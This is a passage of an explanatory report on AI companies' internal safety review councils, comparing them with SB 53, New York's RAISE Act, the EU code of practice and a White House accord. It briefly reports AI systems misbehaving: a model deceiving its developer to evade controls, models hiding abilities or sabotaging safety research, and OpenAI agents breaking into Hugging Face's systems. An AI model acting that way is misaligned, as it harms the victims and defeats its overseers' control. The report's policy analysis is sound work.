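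The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a substantial catastrophic danger, or punish them for it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send each user monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by chance, which such a channel might have prevented. Staff in other jobs, such as sales, must rely on California's older whistleblower law.

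The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That maximum is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The wording doesn't limit this to public statements, so it might cover a false assurance to a company's own directors that a model had passed review.

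Under SB 53, it would be illegal for a company to release a new model without a review that its framework required, but the company would not have to report doing so. The "critical safety incidents" that companies must report within 15 days mostly involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The state would therefore probably learn of a skipped review only from an employee. Microsoft very likely bypassed the joint safety board in a similar way when it tested GPT-4 in India, but SB 53 probably would not have covered that test. Outside estimates put GPT-4 below the law's computing threshold, and the law regulates the company that trained a model, not a partner that puts it in a product.

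An override usually remains legal, since a framework such as OpenAI's allows it.

This approach gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate senior review" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of a council vote before every release. A company can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the rules quietly. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

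### New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to change it. She thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

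New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, and to report safety incidents. Amendments to the act adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

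Bypassing a published framework will therefore also be illegal in New York, starting in January. The main difference may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department normally supervises banks and insurers, which are used to detailed requirements for risk officers and internal controls. If the office wrote similar requirements for AI companies, it could settle some questions that California leaves to each company, such as whether reviewers may report to the head of the product they are judging.

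The Trump administration has tried to limit such state laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) described the California duties as in effect in July. By October, Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

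SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a company to deliver a model before it could finish its own review, the company might legally be able to skip the review.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused and has to show compliance by other means.

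The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and it is much more specific than SB 53 about who should be responsible for risk inside a company. It divides the work into four parts and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
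| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Checking that the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with help from outside auditors where appropriate |

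The third row addresses the conflict of interest on many review councils. Under it, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's executive vice president of AI, could manage a model's risks but could not be the executive who monitors how well the company manages them. But the code does not require a council that can veto a release, and the executives who build a model may still decide to launch it.

Signatories also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Google DeepMind's responsibility team could cite this promise if its move to global affairs cut it off from Gemini's developers. Companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, and should tell them about the whistleblower policy every year.

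Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, but a signatory that ignored its own review would lose its easiest way to prove that it obeyed the Act. The code also comes closer than SB 53 to requiring companies to report a skipped review. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards, normally before they release it in the EU. A company that had skipped its review would have to leave a gap in that report, do the work late or mislead the regulator. A test confined to India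 might not require a report until the company brought the model to the EU.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

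- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They promised only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that same day to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem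 Post.

The companies may hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply, which is a little odd. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She heads a firm that sells such audits and has a commercial interest in strict accreditation, but the question is fair because auditors who want their contracts renewed have a reason to be lenient.

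None of the four layers expressly gives anyone the power to stop a release, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

Under the accord, bypassing an internal review would cause no more than embarrassment, perhaps only within the company. An auditor might discover the bypass and tell the board committee, but the published commitments do not require anyone to tell the government or the public. Telling the committee could still matter, because directors would no longer depend on the chief executive for news of safety reviews.

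### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

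OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. These safeguards address the model's own behavior, unlike filters that block users' requests for malware. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

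OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

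OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that cannot pursue a goal for long is less likely to carry out a serious attack by itself, and OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High without proof that it was. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and it explained the narrower meaning at the launch, when it stood to benefit from it. If companies can settle doubts about their own rules in this way, the duty to follow those rules constrains them much less.

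The ambiguity protects OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to comply with its framework, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on misleading statements. The outcome of a compliance charge would depend on what the framework actually required. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty over this release.

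The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report, which let outsiders compare them. Outsiders could not have detected a skipped council meeting in the same way.

The group made a similar argument in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models involved had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed that they appeared to have reached it and asked whether OpenAI would have the required safeguards before it continued development. OpenAI evidently did not rate those models Critical, since GPT-6 Astra later became the first to receive that rating.

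In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack had exposed a possible gap in the law, which may not require companies to report an intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

This time Bonta acted. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’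 in new lawsuit* (2026) says the case concerns deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. The lawsuit followed a break-in with an identifiable victim, which gives a prosecutor a much stronger basis for a case than the disputed sentence in a framework behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.

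## What the cases share and where they differ

The review bodies at these companies differ most in what starts a review and in whether a product team has to follow the result. Executives have the final authority in almost every case where that information is public.

| Body and founding year | Members and chair | What starts a review | Power | Who can overrule it | Known refusal | Known bypass or override |
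|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sensitive-use review (Aether from 2017, Office of Responsible AI from 2019) | Permanent staff under Natasha Crampton | Possible effects on legal status or life opportunities, safety or human rights | Binding on product teams | Senior leadership team | Face recognition at traffic stops | None proved |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board (procedures from 2021) | Not published | Capability thresholds | Unclear | Unclear | None public | GPT-4 test in India, very likely a bypass |
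| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council (2018) | Reportedly more than a dozen executives and engineers, chair not published | Escalation by lower reviewers | Binding on product teams | Presumably the chief executive | General-purpose face recognition | Bard, where a manager reportedly removed an objection |
| Google Cloud's deals committee (by 2020) | Four senior executives in 2021, chair not published | A customer's request for custom AI | Binding, by unanimous vote | A more senior body | Credit scoring | None public |
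| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (by 2018) | Rotating senior leaders, with Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs | Possible ethical or safety risks | Apparently advisory | Not published | None public | None public |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2023) | Unnamed leaders, with a chair picked by management | A model covered by the Preparedness Framework | Advisory | Chief executive or a delegate | None credited to the group | None proved |
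| Meta's departmental sign-off (year not published) | Legal, policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist, no known chair | New chatbot standards | Unclear | Presumably the chief executive | None public | Parental controls, which leaders reportedly rejected |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board (2018 or 2019) | Department leaders, with Francesca Rossi and Betsy Greytok as co-chairs | A listed use or escalation | Binding for listed uses | Presumably the Policy Advisory Committee | Detecting fevers and masks | None public |
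| Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use (2018) | Staff under Paula Goldman, with an advisory council | A complaint or the office's research | Advisory | Chief executive | Online sales of assault weapons | None public |

All four bodies with binding power have a documented refusal. Among the other five, only Salesforce's office does, and its refusal was a general rule that the chief executive accepted. However, the type of case may explain this difference better than the reviewers' power does, because the four with binding power mostly judge particular uses and products, while three of the other five judge models.

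Most of the entries in the last column come from lawsuits and leaks, but no lawsuit or leak appears to have exposed the work of IBM's board or Google DeepMind's council.

### Five ways in which review failed

The failures differ in what went wrong:

- Nobody started the review. Microsoft very likely tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.
- Someone wrongly reported that a review had taken place or was unnecessary. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one.
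- A manager or executive changed or overruled the reviewers' conclusion. Jen Gennai reportedly removed a recommendation to block Bard.
- The reviewers approved something harmful. Several Meta departments signed off on standards that allowed romantic chatbot conversations with children, although Meta says those passages were errors.
- The company moved or dismissed the reviewers. Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team in 2023.

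Making reviewers' decisions binding might have protected the two people who assessed Bard, but it would not have helped in India, where nobody asked for a decision, or at Meta, where the reviewers said yes.

A company could prevent skipped reviews with software that keeps a model offline until reviewers record their approval. Directors could guard against false reports by asking for the reviewers' own documents, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI. A manager who disagrees with an assessment could attach a note instead of editing the assessment. A company could also require its directors' consent before it dismisses senior reviewers. Mistaken approvals are harder to prevent because everyone has followed the rules. A second opinion from people outside the company may be the best protection.

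The known cases are a poor guide to which failure is most common. Layoffs and harmful products tend to become public without anyone investigating the review process. If a company skips the review of a product that turns out to be harmless, outsiders will probably never know, so skipped reviews are likely to be more common than the known cases suggest.

### Refusals of uses and refusals of models

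Microsoft, Google and IBM have publicly acknowledged refusing about ten particular uses, products or deals. The closest equivalents for models are Google's decision in 2022 to keep its image generator Imagen from the public and OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether a review council made either decision.

There are good reasons to expect a real difference between reviews of uses and reviews of models. A company that refuses a use loses one customer or one product, and it can still sell the technology for other purposes. Refusing a model can waste months of training and delay every product that depends on it. Model reviewers also have more alternatives to a refusal, such as stronger filters, a smaller release or more training. Even a real refusal can look like a delay, as when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only weeks after the planned date for the version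 it shelved.

But companies also review far more uses than models, which would make use review look much stricter even if the refusal rates were the same. At a 2% refusal rate, a company that reviews 450 uses a year would refuse nine of them, while a company that reviews ten models a year would refuse one about every five years.

Uneven publicity further distorts the comparison. Much of what is known about refused uses comes from a single 2021 Reuters investigation, in which staff at Google, IBM and Microsoft described their own companies' refusals. Disclosing an old refusal of an unnamed customer makes a company look principled and reveals little about its business. Competitors and investors may take a shelved model as a sign that the company is in trouble, and OpenAI confirmed its decision only after a newspaper reported it.

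Timing also affects the comparison, because most known refusals of uses came before ChatGPT, while most reviews of frontier models came after it, when companies were under more pressure to launch. A fair comparison would need figures on uses refused since 2023, and Microsoft, which publishes the most detailed caseload, does not include them. Use review probably does produce more refusals, because refusing a use costs a company less than refusing a model release, but the public record is not enough to determine how many more.

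### What ethics staff told researchers

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They found three main obstacles to ethics work. Product launches took priority over ethics, the work was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations (one intern had three bosses in three months) broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

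The same intern worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down, and he could not recall seeing evidence that strong. Another interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch someday, and he had no protection if he did.

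A few interviewees described a more formal system, in which teams had to complete an impact assessment and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". "Sensitive use" is Microsoft's term, but the study does not identify the companies. These interviewees usually liked the system because it caught problems that product teams were not yet trained to notice. Most of the others had to persuade product teams one at a time. A director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

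Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but their answers are worrying because many reviews begin only when a product team files a form.

The interviews may be biased in either direction. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the researchers may have missed some of the worst cases. But dissatisfied staff may have been more willing to talk. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

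### Board design and safety grades

Schuett and colleagues considered five choices a company faces in setting up an ethics board: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not test whether any design works.

Several of their recommendations apply directly to the councils. They argue that a company should not be able to remove members for their decisions, whereas OpenAI's leaders can replace members of the Safety Advisory Group after a year. They also warn that managers may delay information or bury it in long documents, and advise boards to check information against several sources. OpenAI's group had little time for such checks before the launch of GPT-4o.

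Voting rules also matter, because a council that needs a large majority may deadlock. A deadlock stops a launch if the product needs the council's approval, but lets it go ahead if the council has to vote to stop it.

Schuett and colleagues see a board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates the work of other teams. An extra layer is useful when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it has the same weakness as Meta's shared sign-off.

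Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. These grades have limited relevance to review councils because they mainly measure a company's legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers.

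The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant because they partly depend on who is responsible for risk and who oversees that person. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The experts criticized Meta for giving its directors no power over deployment decisions, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. xAI had not specified who made such decisions.

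Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce were not among the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company could therefore earn a good grade for a well-written policy it does not follow.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives much of a review council's work to one person. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and interprets unclear rules. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not apply to most uses that Microsoft's and IBM's reviewers consider. The role dates from the policy's first version, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's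 chief science officer, took it on in 2024.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a Risk Report on its models and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer read both, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They must share their decision, the report and the criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors.

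Anthropic's policy calls for approval by both the chief executive and the officer, which on a plain reading gives the officer a veto that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. However, its governance rules do not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

A single officer can decide faster than a council and avoids the problem of shared responsibility. But one person has less knowledge than a dozen people from different departments and is easier to pressure. A co-founder is senior enough to refuse a launch but presumably has a large financial stake in the company.

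The policy has several protections against a weak or compromised officer. At least 200 employees must be able to read the unredacted Risk Report. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one director must receive it. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether it made the right decisions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers.

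If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a sensible safeguard because a company can use that argument to excuse almost anything that a competitor is also doing.

But the officer now enforces a weaker promise. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace, and it says it remains free to pause. One expert quoted by the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

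In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six. None of the review councils appears to have published a similar list. Publishing the list was a good example of openness, but Anthropic judged its own compliance and then relaxed one of the rules it had broken.

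Anthropic's plan to go public may put the officer under more pressure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If that is right, they can override one of the main outside checks on the officer and the chief executive.

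### The case for internal review

Much of this work would be difficult or impossible for outsiders. A staff reviewer can ask an engineer about last night's test results, while an outside panel usually has to wait for what the company chooses to send. Critics can reply that executives control the staff's access too, as Google's decision to move Google DeepMind's responsibility team showed.

Internal reviewers can also start early, when a product is still easy to change. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that most of the anger about late objections would disappear if teams asked for advice sooner. Microsoft's reviewers had this early influence on Copilot Health. But if reviewers can work quickly, executives may expect every review to fit the launch schedule.

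A council also brings together people who notice different problems, but it often lacks the people a product affects. More experts from the same company may not know what those people would say. Salesforce partly addresses this by including outsiders on its advisory council.

Past decisions can make later ones faster and more consistent, as Google Cloud's policy on credit scoring did. But most precedents are secret, so a company can usually abandon one without explaining why. Google was an exception when it explained why it began to allow realistic pictures of people.

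### The case against it

Reviewers depend on the executives they are supposed to restrain, so we should expect councils to refuse mainly what top executives don't much want. The public record fits this prediction, as no council is known to have stopped a launch or sale that the chief executive was determined to go ahead with.

An ineffective council may be worse than none if it reassures customers and regulators, or if product teams treat ethics as the council's job rather than their own. Some ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues said product teams had tried to hand all of the ethics work to them.

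Defenders of internal review can reply that most proposals come from product managers and salespeople far below the chief executive, and a council can stop those without defying anyone powerful. When Google Cloud refused to judge callers' stress from their voices, for example, there was no sign that Google's top executives cared about the deal. Abolishing the council would leave such decisions to the same managers, who are no more independent than the council and would know less about the risks without it.

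This defense of internal review is convincing for ordinary cases, but much less so for a flagship model that the chief executive wants to launch before a competitor does. In that situation, reviewers need to be protected by people the chief executive cannot dismiss, and none of these councils is known to have such protection.
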